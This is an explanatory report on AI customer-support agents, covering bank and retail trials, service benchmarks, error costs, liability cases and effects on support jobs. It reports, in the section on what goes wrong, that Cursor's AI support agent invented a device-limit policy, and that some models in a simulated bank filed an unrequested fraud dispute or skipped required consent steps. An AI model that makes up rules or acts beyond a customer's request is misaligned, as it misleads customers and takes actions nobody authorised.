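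*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes five AI agents at Nubank, an online bank with more than 100 million customers. After a conversation, Nubank asks customers how likely they are to recommend the service. The AI agents scored 1.1 points lower than expert human workers for managing cards, 6.2 points lower for explaining products, 7.1 for credit limits and 10 for card deliveries. The gap was largest, at 23.6 points, for customers in debt, whose conversations were the most sensitive.

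Nubank didn't randomly assign customers to people or software in this comparison. Its AI agents pass difficult cases to people, so the human workers probably had the harder conversations, and the true gap may be larger than the gap in scores. Nubank did use randomised tests to compare versions of its AI agents. The first version of the card-delivery agent could only search help pages or transfer the customer. Later versions could look up deliveries, detect frustration and order a replacement card. The share of customers who didn't need a person rose by 29 percentage points, and the satisfaction score rose by 37 points.

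Giving AI more authority can also create new problems. In *When AI Decides*, Fang, Yuan and Zhang report a randomised trial with nearly a million customers of an online retailer. An AI agent offered some customers a partial refund and let them keep the product, while the others had to return it for a full refund. The retailer paid out more in refunds but saved on processing, and customers bought more afterwards, so its profit rose. Some customers also seemed to take advantage of the system. Because the comparison group went through the usual returns process, the trial tested a more generous policy along with the software.

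An AI agent also depends on what it can look up. T-Tech built another agent to answer questions about its referral programme, which pays customers for inviting friends. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (*Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, 2026) checked 8,680 factual claims in human workers' past replies and could confirm only 75 percent from the records available to the software. About half of the unconfirmed claims involved missing or incomplete customer records.

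The evidence comparing AI with human staff is weaker for sales. In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) tested his own company's AI sales agent on 20 websites with staffed chat. Of the visitors who chatted with the AI agent, 11.26 percent bought something, compared with 11.20 percent of those who chatted with a person. Selling is a different job from fixing a customer's problem, and a company's trial of its own product needs independent confirmation.

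A more neutral comparison is under way at the University of Hong Kong. *Boundaries of Generative AI Capabilities in Multi-tasking Environments* (Wu, 2026) is a registered trial in which hired students play customers and make 1,228 inquiries to an AI agent or a human worker without knowing which. It will compare the two on standardised questions that need accurate answers, on persuasion, and on tasks that combine both. The trial was due to end in October 2026, and the registry entry, last updated in July, gives no results.

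### What customers do when a company offers a bot

Many customers say they would use a company's chatbot, but few do. Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 consumers and business customers in February and March. Forty-nine percent said they would have been willing to use a chatbot the last time they contacted customer service if the company had provided one, but only 7 percent had used one. Eric Keller, an analyst at Gartner, blames earlier bots that misunderstood people or made it harder to reach a person. Only 27 percent of customers said they would try a chatbot again after a bad experience, which supports his view. But part of the gap may exist simply because some of these companies didn't offer a chatbot.

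Customers are willing to use AI for service problems, but Gartner found that they were about three times as likely to use an outside tool such as ChatGPT as the company's own chatbot. Use of outside tools had nearly doubled in a year, while use of company chatbots had not changed since 2022. An outside tool can explain a warranty or help write a complaint, but customers still have to contact the company for anything that involves their account.

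When Gartner asked customers who were unwilling to deal with AI what might change their minds, the most common answer was the option to switch to a person. Half of all customers said that companies' use of generative AI made service easier. These are opinions, which can differ widely from behaviour, as they did with the 49 percent who said they would use a chatbot.

Customers can also react differently when they know they are talking to a machine. Tannenbaum cites a 2019 field experiment on loan renewals in which chatbots sold as well as proficient workers when customers didn't know they were chatbots. Telling customers at the start cut purchases by more than 79 percent. On Taobao, suspicion about who was answering could be one trigger of an emotional escalation.

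Some of this resistance may fade with experience. Before the current generation of language models, a large telecommunications company replaced its press-a-number phone menus with AI that understood speech. For a while, customers spent longer with the machine and asked for a person more often. Complaints fell and stayed lower. They fell immediately for simple requests, but for complex ones customers seemed to need some practice with the system first. Complaints and requests for a person both rose when the software misheard people. The Taobao experiment gave customers only 17 days with the AI agent, which may be too short to show this adjustment.

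### Closed without a person, but not necessarily solved

A chatbot can close a conversation without resolving the customer's problem. In T-Tech's referral programme, the old scripted chatbot closed 63.3 percent of conversations without a person, but 34.1 percent of contacts led to another within 48 hours. Stoianov and colleagues ran an eight-day randomised test of a new AI agent against the chatbot, with about 17,500 conversations in each group. The new agent closed 80.8 percent without a person, and repeat contact fell to 28.9 percent.

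Both numbers improved, so the AI agent probably solved more problems and didn't just make it harder to reach a person. But four out of five still overstates the share of problems it solved. If 28.9 percent of conversations led to another contact, at most 71.1 percent ended without a person and without the customer coming back. That share could be as low as 52 percent if the software had closed every conversation that led to another contact.

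Repeat contact is also an imperfect measure, because customers who give up or switch to another company don't contact the first one again. A 48-hour limit also misses problems that Alibaba's seven-day limit would catch, since a customer waiting for a refund may not notice for several days that it hasn't arrived.

An automation rate can include failed conversations, depending on how a study defines a closed one. In a trial comparing an AI agent with human workers, Borovkov and colleagues counted a session as automated if the agent was waiting for a reply and the customer didn't answer in time. If the customer wrote again later, that counted as a new session. This measure therefore didn't distinguish satisfied customers who had no reason to reply from frustrated ones who gave up. Evaluators provided a check by judging whether each sampled chat had resolved the customer's issue.

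Gupta and colleagues point out that a company can also raise its AI agent's satisfaction score by sending difficult cases and frustrated customers straight to people, but this lowers the share of customers the agent serves alone. Pushing the agent to keep more conversations raises that share and lowers the score. Neither number means much without the other, and a company that publishes only one can choose whichever looks better.

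Human staff can get more work even as service improves. K R, Kausikan and colleagues (2026), in *Replacing Rule-Based Bots with AI Agents*, studied a software company that replaced its scripted chatbot with an AI agent. Over the next seven months, more work reached human staff than in a comparable seven-month period before the change, and more of it involved troubleshooting. Resolution improved after a transition period. These are early findings from a before-and-after comparison, so the extra work may reflect a growing number of customers. But a manager who looked only at containment, the share of conversations handled without human staff, could easily have judged the AI agent a failure.

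## How often do AI agents get it wrong, and what do errors cost?

Ratings and repeat contact give only a rough idea of how often AI agents make mistakes, so researchers have built tests with known correct outcomes. As of late 2026, the best models answer about 97 percent of easy questions correctly but fail about half the tasks in one of the harder customer service tests. Whether AI agents are accurate enough to replace support workers depends on how often people make mistakes and how much a mistake costs.

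### What goes wrong

In April 2025, users of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, found that it logged them out when they switched computers. One of them wrote to customer support and got a reply from "Sam", who said that a subscription covered only one device, as a security feature. Sam was an AI agent and had made up the rule.

An AI agent that can change a customer's account can also take the wrong action there. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated customer who wanted to exchange a lamp for a less bright one, preferably with a mains adapter. The AI agent had access to the shop's whole inventory and still chose the wrong lamp. In Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, a 2026 test involving a simulated bank, some models correctly ordered a replacement card but then filed a fraud dispute that the customer had not asked for.

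AI agents can also fail to hand a customer over to a human. When customers at the simulated bank became frustrated, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 searched for the bank's rules on transferring them, while weaker models stuck to their original plan. On Taobao, late handovers went worst.

Sometimes an AI agent lacks information it needs, as with the incomplete customer records at T-Tech. It then has to leave something out or guess, and a more capable model would not change that.

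Two customers with the same problem can also get different answers, because a language model picks its words partly at random. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists misunderstanding what the customer wants as another common failure.

Yao and colleagues counted some of these errors in 40 conversations in which GPT-4o, then OpenAI's best model, had failed a task at a simulated online shop. Flaws in the test caused four of the failures. Of the other 36, 55 percent were due to wrong details, such as the wrong lamp or a miscalculated price. Another 25 percent were due to wrong decisions, usually because the agent had missed a rule. In 19 percent, the agent dealt with only part of what the customer wanted. One customer asked to correct the address on all of their orders, and the agent stopped after checking one.

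### Checking the database instead of the conversation

τ-bench ("tau-bench") comes from Sierra, a company that sells AI agents for customer service. It has 115 tasks at the online shop and 50 at an airline. For each one, a second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the AI agent can't see. One customer, "Mei Davis", wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves her the most money, and she wants to know both amounts.

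The AI agent gets a policy document and a set of tools for looking up and changing orders. It has to work out that the shop's rules allow only one of Mei's two requests, find the better one and carry it out. The testers wrote each task so that only one outcome is right. A program compares the shop's final database with the correct one and checks that the agent told Mei what she needed to know, in this case two sums of money. The agent can phrase its messages in any way.

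This check is quick and objective, but it misses errors that don't show up in the database. If the agent returns the water bottle without asking Mei to confirm, it breaks the shop's rules and still passes.

GPT-4o completed 61.2 percent of the shop tasks and 35.2 percent of the airline tasks. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy document, its shop score fell by only 4.4 points, which suggests it had mostly been relying on common sense. Its score fell by 22.4 points at the airline, where baggage allowances depend on cabin and membership level. An AI agent is therefore likely to make more errors at a company with unusual rules than at one with rules customers would guess.

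### Right once or right every time

An average score does not show whether an agent gives the same customer problem the same treatment each time. Yao and colleagues proposed a measure for this, pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k separate attempts. If every attempt has a 0.9 chance of success and the attempts are independent, then over eight attempts

pass^8 = 0.9^8 ≈ 0.43

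So an agent that is right nine times out of ten gets all eight attempts right less than half of the time.

Now suppose another agent always succeeds at nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth. Its average is also 90 percent, but so is its pass^8. A company would much rather have this agent than one that fails at random, because testing would reveal the tenth task and the company could send it to a person.

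Real models fall between the two. GPT-4o's pass^8 at the shop was just under 25 percent. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, the figure would have been about 2 percent (0.61^8), so it must have solved some tasks nearly every time.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently AI models answer questions unrelated to customer service, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each question came in four slightly different versions. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on one try. When each model answered all four versions four times, it got all 16 answers right for 85.8 percent of the questions on average. About three-quarters of all wrong answers came from misreading images, which matters less in a text chat. On questions without images, the nine best models got all 16 answers right for 83 to 97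 percent of the questions.

Across the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested, about half of the lost consistency came from versions of a question that a model got wrong every time, and half from versions it got right only sometimes. Only the errors that a model makes every time are easy to find in advance. Models also sometimes gave the answer to the well-known version of a riddle when the question differed in a key detail. An AI customer service agent could make a similar mistake if a shop's return policy differs from the usual one.

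### How far scores have risen

Sierra has extended τ-bench twice. In June 2025, *τ²-bench* added problems in which the customer also has to do something, as in technical support for a phone. *τ³-Bench*, released in March 2026, added phone calls and the simulated bank. By then, leading models were routinely completing more than 80 percent of the shop, airline and phone support tasks. Part of this rise came from Sierra correcting tasks whose expected answers were wrong or ambiguous, but most of it probably reflects better models.

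The bank tasks are much harder. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) gives the AI agent 698 documents to search, on topics from card fees to internal procedures. The average task requires 9.5 actions and information from 18.6 documents. Some of the tools appear only in the documents, so the agent has to find them there before it can use them. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks to freeze a card, but the bank's rules require the agent to cancel it instead.

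The best model at launch, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5 percent of these tasks. Searching was only part of the difficulty, because the best score was still below 40 percent when Shi and colleagues gave the models exactly the right documents. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4 percent with half as many searches as GPT-5.2. It searched for specific things and searched again when the conversation changed direction.

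Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max has the best score, 51.3 percent, in Artificial Analysis' independent *τ³-Banking Benchmark* ranking. Models from xAI and Meta are within a point of it. The set-up may differ from Sierra's, so the two sets of scores are not strictly comparable, but the success rate seems to have about doubled within a year.

The table compares results on one attempt with results when every attempt had to succeed. The fourth row comes from *BizAgentBench* (2026), a test of long business tasks.

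| Test | Model | One attempt | Every attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated shop, 2024 | GPT-4o | 61.2% | Under 25% (8 attempts) |
| Simulated bank, March 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% (4 attempts) |
| Simulated bank, later in 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% (4 attempts) |
| Long business tasks, October 2026 | GPT-6 Sol | 61.3% | 40.0% (3 attempts) |
| Easy questions, November 2026 | Five best models | 96–98% | 85.8% (16 answers over four versions) |

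Phone calls remain a weak point for AI agents. In Sierra's realistic simulated calls, with background noise and customers who interrupt, voice agents completed 26 to 38 percent of tasks, while text agents that reason before they reply completed about 85 percent. The main obstacle was verifying the caller's identity. If the agent misheard one letter of a name or email address, it could not open the account, so the rest of the task failed. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a test with simulated calls to an energy company, found completion rates between 17.3 and 44.7 percent, and a television in the background disrupted most of the systems. Its researchers work for Veris AI, which makes the simulation software.

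### Customers often miss the error

Simulated customers are easier to deal with than real ones. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, asked 451 people to play the customers in the original τ-bench tasks. GPT-5.2, acting as the AI agent, completed 63.6 percent of tasks with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulated customers. The simulated customers were more polite, gave all their details at once and rarely complained when something went wrong. People wrote very short messages 29 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for GPT-4o playing the customer. Published scores may therefore be several points higher than a company would see with its own customers, though the people in this study were also playing a role.

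Zhou and colleagues then asked these participants whether the agent had succeeded, and their answers were almost unrelated to whether the database was right. The participants said yes for 70.6 percent of the conversations that had failed the database check, and judged a third of those that had passed to be failures or only partial successes.

Some of this disagreement arises because the test accepts only one outcome when others may be reasonable. But customers also can't see the database, and callers in *VAmoS Part Deux* often accepted wrong outcomes too. A company that relies on satisfaction surveys will miss these errors, at least until customers discover them, for example when the wrong parcel arrives.

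Customers are even less likely to notice when an agent skips a required step, such as explaining their rights or getting permission before it acts. In *CXBench* (2026), seven models attempted 120 service tasks in regulated industries such as banking, insurance and healthcare. They reached the right outcome in 69.29 percent of attempts, but they also followed the required process in only 13.81 percent. A regulator could object to most of the apparently successful conversations. The low figure may partly reflect how strictly the test applies its rules, and without results from support workers on the same tasks, it is hard to say how unusual it is.

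### People make mistakes too

Yao and colleagues did not test support workers either, so there is no human score to compare with GPT-4o's 61 percent. Kelly and colleagues did give their questions to people, who had pen and paper but no calculator or internet. People correctly answered 90.8 percent of the questions in the final test, a lower score than the top five models got on one try.

Kelly and colleagues chose questions in a way that favoured people. They kept a question only if at least one model got it wrong and at least three out of four people got it right. Human accuracy was 80.3 percent before they removed the questions people found hard.

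People were also less consistent than the models. All four people answered correctly on 63 percent of the final questions, while each of the top five models was right on all four tries for at least 93 percent. Comparing four people with four tries by one model is relevant to customer service because a customer who contacts a company twice will often reach two different workers. But these were general questions, and trained support workers who know their company's products would probably do better on service tasks than these results suggest.

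Evidence from real customer service is less complete, but it also shows that people make many errors. Workers at the software firm that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied left about 18 percent of problems unsolved before they had an AI assistant. The trials at T-Tech and on Taobao gave little sign that AI agents solved far fewer of the problems they were given than people did, though on Taobao the agents handled only the most standard problems.

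### How many errors a company can afford

An AI agent can make more mistakes than a person and still save a company money. Suppose that a contact costs $5 when a support worker handles it and $1 when an AI agent does. If the AI agent hands over, the company pays for both. Suppose also that the worker's part then costs 19 percent more than an ordinary contact, or $5.95, because the worker has to find out what has already happened. These numbers are only illustrative. The average cost of a contact that starts with the AI agent is:

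cost = $1 + share handed over × $5.95

If the AI agent hands 65 percent of contacts over to people, as on Taobao, the cost per contact is $4.87 and the company saves 13 cents. At 10 percent, the cost is $1.60 and the company saves $3.40. Above about 67 percent, the AI agent costs more than having people answer every contact.

Errors reduce this saving. Suppose each mishandled contact costs $50 in refunds, extra work and lost business. With 10 percent of contacts handed over, the company breaks even when the AI agent's error rate is about 7 percentage points higher than the human rate ($3.40 ÷ $50). If people mishandle 10 contacts in a hundred, the company breaks even when the AI agent mishandles about 17. The next table shows how this margin changes.

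| Contacts handed over | Cost per contact | Margin if an error costs $10 | Margin if it costs $50 | Margin if it costs $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | $4.87 | 1.3 points | 0.3 points | 0.03 points |
| 40% | $3.38 | 16 points | 3.2 points | 0.3 points |
| 10% | $1.60 | 34 points | 6.8 points | 0.7 points |

A wrong answer about a $20 order costs little, and the company may refund the customer. Unlike a bank, a shop that sells cheap clothes can therefore tolerate an AI agent that is much less reliable than its staff.

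The same numbers imply when an AI agent should hand a case to a worker. A handover costs $5.95 and an error costs $50, so the agent should hand over a case when the agent is at least 12 percentage points more likely than a worker to get it wrong. This only works if the software can estimate its own chance of error, as T-Tech's second model is meant to do.

Some of the assumptions are debatable. The 19 percent comes roughly from technical escalations on Taobao, which took about a fifth longer than ordinary chats. But that figure covers the whole chat, including the part with the AI agent, so the worker may have spent less extra time. Emotional escalations took much longer.

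The calculation also leaves out supervision. Wang and colleagues report that Alibaba paid the supervising worker for each suitable chat even if the AI agent finished it alone, so the company would have saved little on pay. Workers may also cost less than $5 a contact. At $2 a contact, with 10 percent of contacts handed over and errors costing $50 each, the margin shrinks from 7 points to 1.5.

The $1 figure for an AI contact could be too high. GPT-4o cost Yao and colleagues 38 cents per conversation at the simulated shop in 2024, although a company would also have to pay to build and maintain the system. Even if the AI contact were free, the saving at a 65 percent handover rate would be only $1.13. A company with that many handovers gains far more from reducing them than from finding a cheaper model.

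### Who pays when the AI agent is wrong

An average of $50 can include a few very expensive mistakes. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied afterwards, but Air Canada refused his claim.

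Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this in February 2024, holding that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that the customer, Moffatt, had no reason to check one page against another. It found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate. The airline had to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

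The chatbot may not have used generative AI, and the decision does not bind other courts. But the reasoning would also apply to a language model, because the tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the website. A company also can't avoid liability by publishing the correct policy elsewhere.

Cursor's AI support agent invented a company policy. Users discussed the supposed rule on Reddit and Hacker News, and some cancelled their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a co-founder, then wrote that there was no such policy and that the bot had given an incorrect response. The company refunded the customer who had written to support and began labelling AI-written support emails.

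The Cursor reply was a single email, but it spread because readers took it for company policy. A support worker who misremembers a rule usually misleads only the customers they serve, but an AI agent may give the same wrong answer to every customer who asks the same question. Errors can therefore accumulate before anyone notices, though the company can also correct them all at once.

### Laws that give customers a right to a person

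Some governments have decided that customers should be able to reach a person regardless of AI's error rate. Spain's Law 10/2025, from December 2025, requires large companies and providers of basic services to let customers ask for a human, and bars them from relying on automated answers alone. Companies have until the end of 2026 to comply.

European Union rules are narrower. Since June 2026, EU countries have had to apply Directive 2023/2673, which covers financial services sold remotely, such as online. When a firm uses a chatbot or similar tool to explain a contract, the consumer can ask for a person before signing. The EU's data protection regulation, in force since 2018, also lets people demand human review of some fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. An ordinary refund dispute would probably not qualify.

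U.S. Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act in July 2025. The bill would require companies to tell customers when they are dealing with AI and to transfer them to a person in the United States if they ask. The Senate sent it to committee, and most bills never get past that stage.

All of these rules allow a company to let an AI agent answer first. They set a minimum for staffing, and its cost depends on how many customers ask for a person. In the example above, the company would save only about $1 per contact if half of its customers did.

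### Do errors stop AI from replacing people?

Singh (2026), in an opinion piece for TechRadar, argues that AI should augment human judgment in customer service, not replace it. The test results give this view some support. An AI agent handling complicated requests for a bank without supervision would get many of them wrong, and customers would miss some of the mistakes. The process failures in *CXBench* are a particular problem for regulated companies, which may have to prove that they followed the rules.

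However, the tests do not measure the share of all customers an AI agent would fail. Their designers made the tasks hard on purpose, and most people who contact a bank don't need an answer drawn from 18 documents. Companies also choose which contacts the software handles. An agent that fails half of the bank tasks could still be reliable at reporting balances and replacing cards, and automating those contacts alone reduces the work left for employees.

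Error rates are also falling quickly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got at least one of 16 answers wrong on 16.6 percent of Kelly and colleagues' questions, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra did so on 7.6 percent. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Fable fell from 50.3 percent in version 5.1 to 26.3 percent in version 5.2. Anyone who argues that AI can't replace support workers because it makes mistakes needs to recheck that claim with nearly every new model, and to compare AI's mistakes with those support workers make.

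For now, errors seem to limit which customer contacts a company can hand to software more than whether it can hand over any. Software should be able to handle more of them as models get better at reasoning through rules and recognising when they need help. This will happen more slowly where the obstacle is the company's own systems.

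## If AI gets more done per worker, are fewer workers needed?

If the number of customer contacts stays the same, fewer workers are needed. Economists who expect the jobs to survive argue that cheaper service will bring in more contacts, or that AI will leave people with other work worth paying for. Simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much extra work would be needed to keep the same number of workers.

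### How many workers a company needs

A company can estimate its staffing with one formula:

workers needed = contacts × share left to people × time per contact ÷ productive hours per worker

Productive hours are the hours a worker spends on customers, excluding breaks, training and waiting for the next chat. If a company handles 720,000 contacts a month and each takes 10 minutes of a worker's time on average, it needs 120,000 productive hours a month. With 120 productive hours a month per worker, it needs 1,000 workers.

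If an AI assistant raises each worker's output by 15 percent, as at the software firm that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, a contact takes 8.7 minutes and the company needs only 870 workers (1,000 ÷ 1.15). If the assistant shortens contacts by only 1.1 percent, as on Taobao, the company needs 989.

The company can cut those 130 posts without laying anyone off. In the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026), Dennis Donovan, who advises companies on where to put call centres, estimates that 30 to 45 percent of American contact-centre workers leave each year. At 35 percent, about 29 of the company's 1,000 workers would leave in the first month. If it stopped hiring, it would be down to 870 in just under five months.

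After the freeze, the company has fewer departing workers to replace, so it hires about 305 people a year instead of 350. Donovan estimates that American employers need more than 750,000 replacement hires a year for this kind of work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects a loss of 142,000 customer service jobs by 2035, which equals about ten weeks of that hiring.

A hiring freeze reduces staff more slowly if workers stay longer, which they may do when other jobs are scarce or when an AI assistant makes the job less unpleasant. If turnover halved, the same cut would take about nine months.

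### When software settles whole contacts

An AI agent reduces the share of contacts that people handle. If it resolves 40 percent of them and the rest still take 10 minutes on average, the company needs 600 workers instead of 1,000. But software usually gets the short, simple contacts. If those averaged 6 minutes, the other 60 percent already averaged 12.7 minutes, and the company needs 760 workers.

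Handovers add work. If the AI agent starts every contact, and each one it hands over takes the worker 19 percent longer, as in the earlier cost example, the company needs 904 workers.

| Situation | Share left to people | Minutes per contact | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100% | 10 | 1,000 |
| AI assistant, 15% more output | 100% | 8.7 | 870 |
| AI agent settles 40%, the rest average 10 minutes | 60% | 10 | 600 |
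| AI agent settles the easiest 40% | 60% | 12.7 | 760 |
| The same, with handovers taking 19% longer | 60% | 15.1 | 904 |

Support jobs aren't safe just because the remaining work is harder. In the fourth row, the average contact is longer only because the short ones are gone, and no individual contact takes more time than before. Jobs come back only if AI adds work, such as supervising the software or helping customers who have already explained their problem once. In the last row, slower handovers bring back 144 of the 240 lost jobs. If one in five of the contacts that the software closed came back to a worker and took about 7 minutes, the company would need about 960 people, almost as many as at the start.

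Some economists expect this extra work to be large. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* describes a job as a bundle of tasks and argues that what matters is the cost of separating the tasks AI can do from the rest. In customer service, a company often can't tell in advance which contacts are simple, since a routine call about a bug may uncover a much worse problem with the account. A manager at a large customer service firm in Hangzhou that had used a specialised model for two years said that splitting the work would cost too much because it would mean "frequent switches between the AI and human modes".

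T-Tech saved 39 percent in its trial, which suggests that the cost is manageable for at least some companies. At that rate, the company in the example would need about 610 workers. Where T-Tech already had a scripted chatbot, it saved 16 percent, and at that rate the company would need about 840.

### When cheaper service brings more customers

So far we have assumed that the number of customer contacts stays fixed. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that Britain burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient, because cheap steam power had so many new uses. This effect, called the Jevons paradox, can also apply to labour. When each worker gets more done, the service becomes cheaper, and customers may buy so much more of it that the company needs more workers.

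Whether they do depends on the price elasticity of demand, written ε, which is roughly the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1 percent. The economist James Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, works out the link to employment. He assumes that competition pushes the price down to the labour cost of each unit. If output per worker rises by a factor g and wages stay the same, the price is divided by g, and with a constant elasticity, demand is multiplied by g^ε. Each unit needs 1/g as much labour, so:

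employment after ÷ employment before = g^ε ÷ g = g^(ε − 1)

If AI raises output per worker by 15 percent, g is 1.15. Employment then falls by 13 percent if demand doesn't respond at all (ε = 0) and by 7 percent if ε is 0.5. It doesn't change if ε is 1, and it rises by 7 percent if ε is 1.5.

According to Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, everyone does the remaining 10 percent. By the same formula, customers would have to want ten times as much of the service to keep 1,000 workers busy on that last tenth.

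The formula favours the optimistic case because it assumes that labour is the only cost and that the company passes the whole saving on to customers. If wages make up 60 percent of the cost of a contact, a 15 percent gain in output per worker cuts the price by only about 8 percent. With ε at 1.5, employment then falls by 2 percent instead of rising by 7 percent. If the company keeps the saving as profit, there is no price cut to raise demand.

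An industry's elasticity of demand can also change over time. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but people consumed a hundred times as much cotton cloth, so the mills employed more workers. In 1958 the American industry that wove wide fabrics had over 300,000 production workers, and by 2011 it had 16,000. Foreign competition explains some of that loss, but Bessen attributes most of the rise and fall in employment to demand. When cloth was expensive, lower prices let people buy a second set of clothes and then curtains. Once they had most of the cloth they wanted, further price cuts increased sales only slightly, while productivity kept rising, so the mills needed fewer workers.

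### Do people want more customer service?

Customers mostly contact support because something has gone wrong. Someone with a missing parcel won't ask about it three times as often just because answering costs the company less. Most customers also don't pay per contact, so they notice a shorter wait, not a lower price.

A company could pass its savings on to customers by lowering prices, but this would have little effect on how many workers it needs. If customer service makes up 3 percent of the cost of a phone contract, cutting customer service costs by 13 percent makes the contract about 0.4 percent cheaper. Even if customers bought 2 percent more for every 1 percent off the price, the phone company's sales would grow by less than 1 percent, and it would need 876 customer service workers instead of 870.

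Growth is more plausible where companies now ration service by closing at night, leaving callers in a queue or giving buyers of cheap products only a help page. When a contact costs much less, companies may find it profitable to answer in more languages or at any hour, and customers who used to give up may write in. That demand could be very elastic for a while.

At companies that use AI agents, though, software would handle most of the extra contacts. With an AI assistant, every new contact needs a worker, so 15 percent more contacts bring the company back from 870 workers to 1,000. With the AI agent in the table's last row, contacts need to rise by 11 percent to bring it back to 1,000, and in the row above by 32 percent. These two figures assume that the new contacts are as hard as the old ones. If most are simple questions that people didn't bother to ask before, the software settles them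 and few of the jobs come back.

Demand for support therefore looks inelastic at companies that are already easy to reach. The studies of AI assistants and AI agents couldn't measure this, because both groups in each comparison served the same company's customers. If contacts reaching human staff grew faster than the number of customers after companies brought in AI, that would count against this view. K R, Kausikan and colleagues found more work reaching human staff, but they couldn't rule out customer growth as the cause.

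### What cash machines did to bank tellers

Economists often cite bank tellers, who serve customers at the counter, as an example of a job that survived automation. American banks began installing cash machines in the 1970s. A transaction cost a bank 27 cents by machine and $1.07 with a teller, according to David Oks (2026) in *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*. But the number of tellers did not fall as the machines spread.

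Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, gives two reasons. First, a branch in the average urban market needed 20 tellers in 1988 but only 13 in 2004. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more to compete for customers, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent. Second, tellers spent less time handling cash and more time getting to know customers and selling them financial services, which made their remaining work more valuable to the bank.

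The new branches don't quite make up for the teller jobs lost at each branch. With 65 percent as many tellers per branch and 43 percent more branches, banks would have 93 percent as many urban tellers as before. Total teller employment held up anyway, so something else must have helped, perhaps growth outside the cities. The government also loosened its rules on opening branches, so cash machines don't account for all of the new ones.

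Teller jobs did eventually decline, but because of a different technology, mobile banking, which left many customers with no reason to visit a branch. In 2007, 36 percent of customers used branches as their main way of banking, and by 2025 only 9 percent did, according to Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*. The number of full-time tellers fell from 342,000 to 183,000 over the same period, according to FRED's *Employed full time* (2026), a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Bureau of Labor Statistics counts that include part-time workers show a similar fall, from 607,960 in 2007 (*Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007*) to 339,200 in 2025 (*Tellers*), though the two counts may not be strictly comparable. The Bureau projects another 13 percent fall by 2035, but still expects 26,800 openings a year, all to replace people who leave.

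Schickling, the chief economist of the investment company Vanguard, thinks AI is still in its cash machine phase, speeding up some tasks without changing the structure of work. An AI assistant fits that description well, because it makes each chat a little cheaper but the customer still needs a person. An AI agent that settles the problem itself is closer to mobile banking, because the customer no longer needs the worker. Schickling also makes an exception for occupations built around a very narrow set of activities, such as switchboard operators. Support work is broader, but perhaps not by much at companies where most contacts are about refunds and deliveries.

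Customer service jobs would hold up, as teller jobs did at first, if companies used their savings to offer new kinds of service staffed by people. They would fall, as teller jobs later did, if customers no longer needed to contact a person, and that fall could come quickly after years of stability. By 2015, when Bessen's article came out, the number of full-time tellers had already fallen by a fifth from its 2010 level.

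### New tasks to replace the old ones

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, describe three ways technology changes the demand for labour. The displacement effect occurs when machines take over tasks, and it always reduces labour's share of the value that firms produce. The reinstatement effect raises that share when innovation creates new tasks that people do better than machines. Higher productivity can also raise demand for workers in the remaining tasks. Total demand for labour can rise or fall, depending on which effects are larger.

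For support work, this framework predicts that people will do a smaller share of the work on each contact, and that the number of jobs will fall unless new tasks appear fast enough. The new tasks so far include supervising AI agents, checking their conversations and keeping their instructions up to date. To make up for the 130 posts in the first example, the company would need 130 people doing this work full-time. It seems unlikely to need that many unless the software requires constant correction, because one supervisor can watch several conversations, as at T-Tech.

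Acemoglu and Restrepo found that American employment had grown more slowly over the previous thirty years partly because automation was taking over workers' tasks faster while new tasks for workers were appearing more slowly. But their data predate generative AI, and new kinds of work are hard to foresee. New jobs may also appear in other occupations or companies, which helps the economy more than it helps a laid-off support worker.

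Workers do worst when a machine is only slightly cheaper than they are. Daron Acemoglu and other economists call this "so-so automation", as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues explain. The firm replaces people to save a little money, but prices hardly fall, so the saving creates little new demand. The AI agent in the earlier cost example, which hands 65 percent of contacts to people and saves 13 cents per contact, would be so-so automation. A much better AI agent would remove more customer service jobs but also leave customers and companies with more money to spend elsewhere.

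### Fewer workers with better pay, or more with worse

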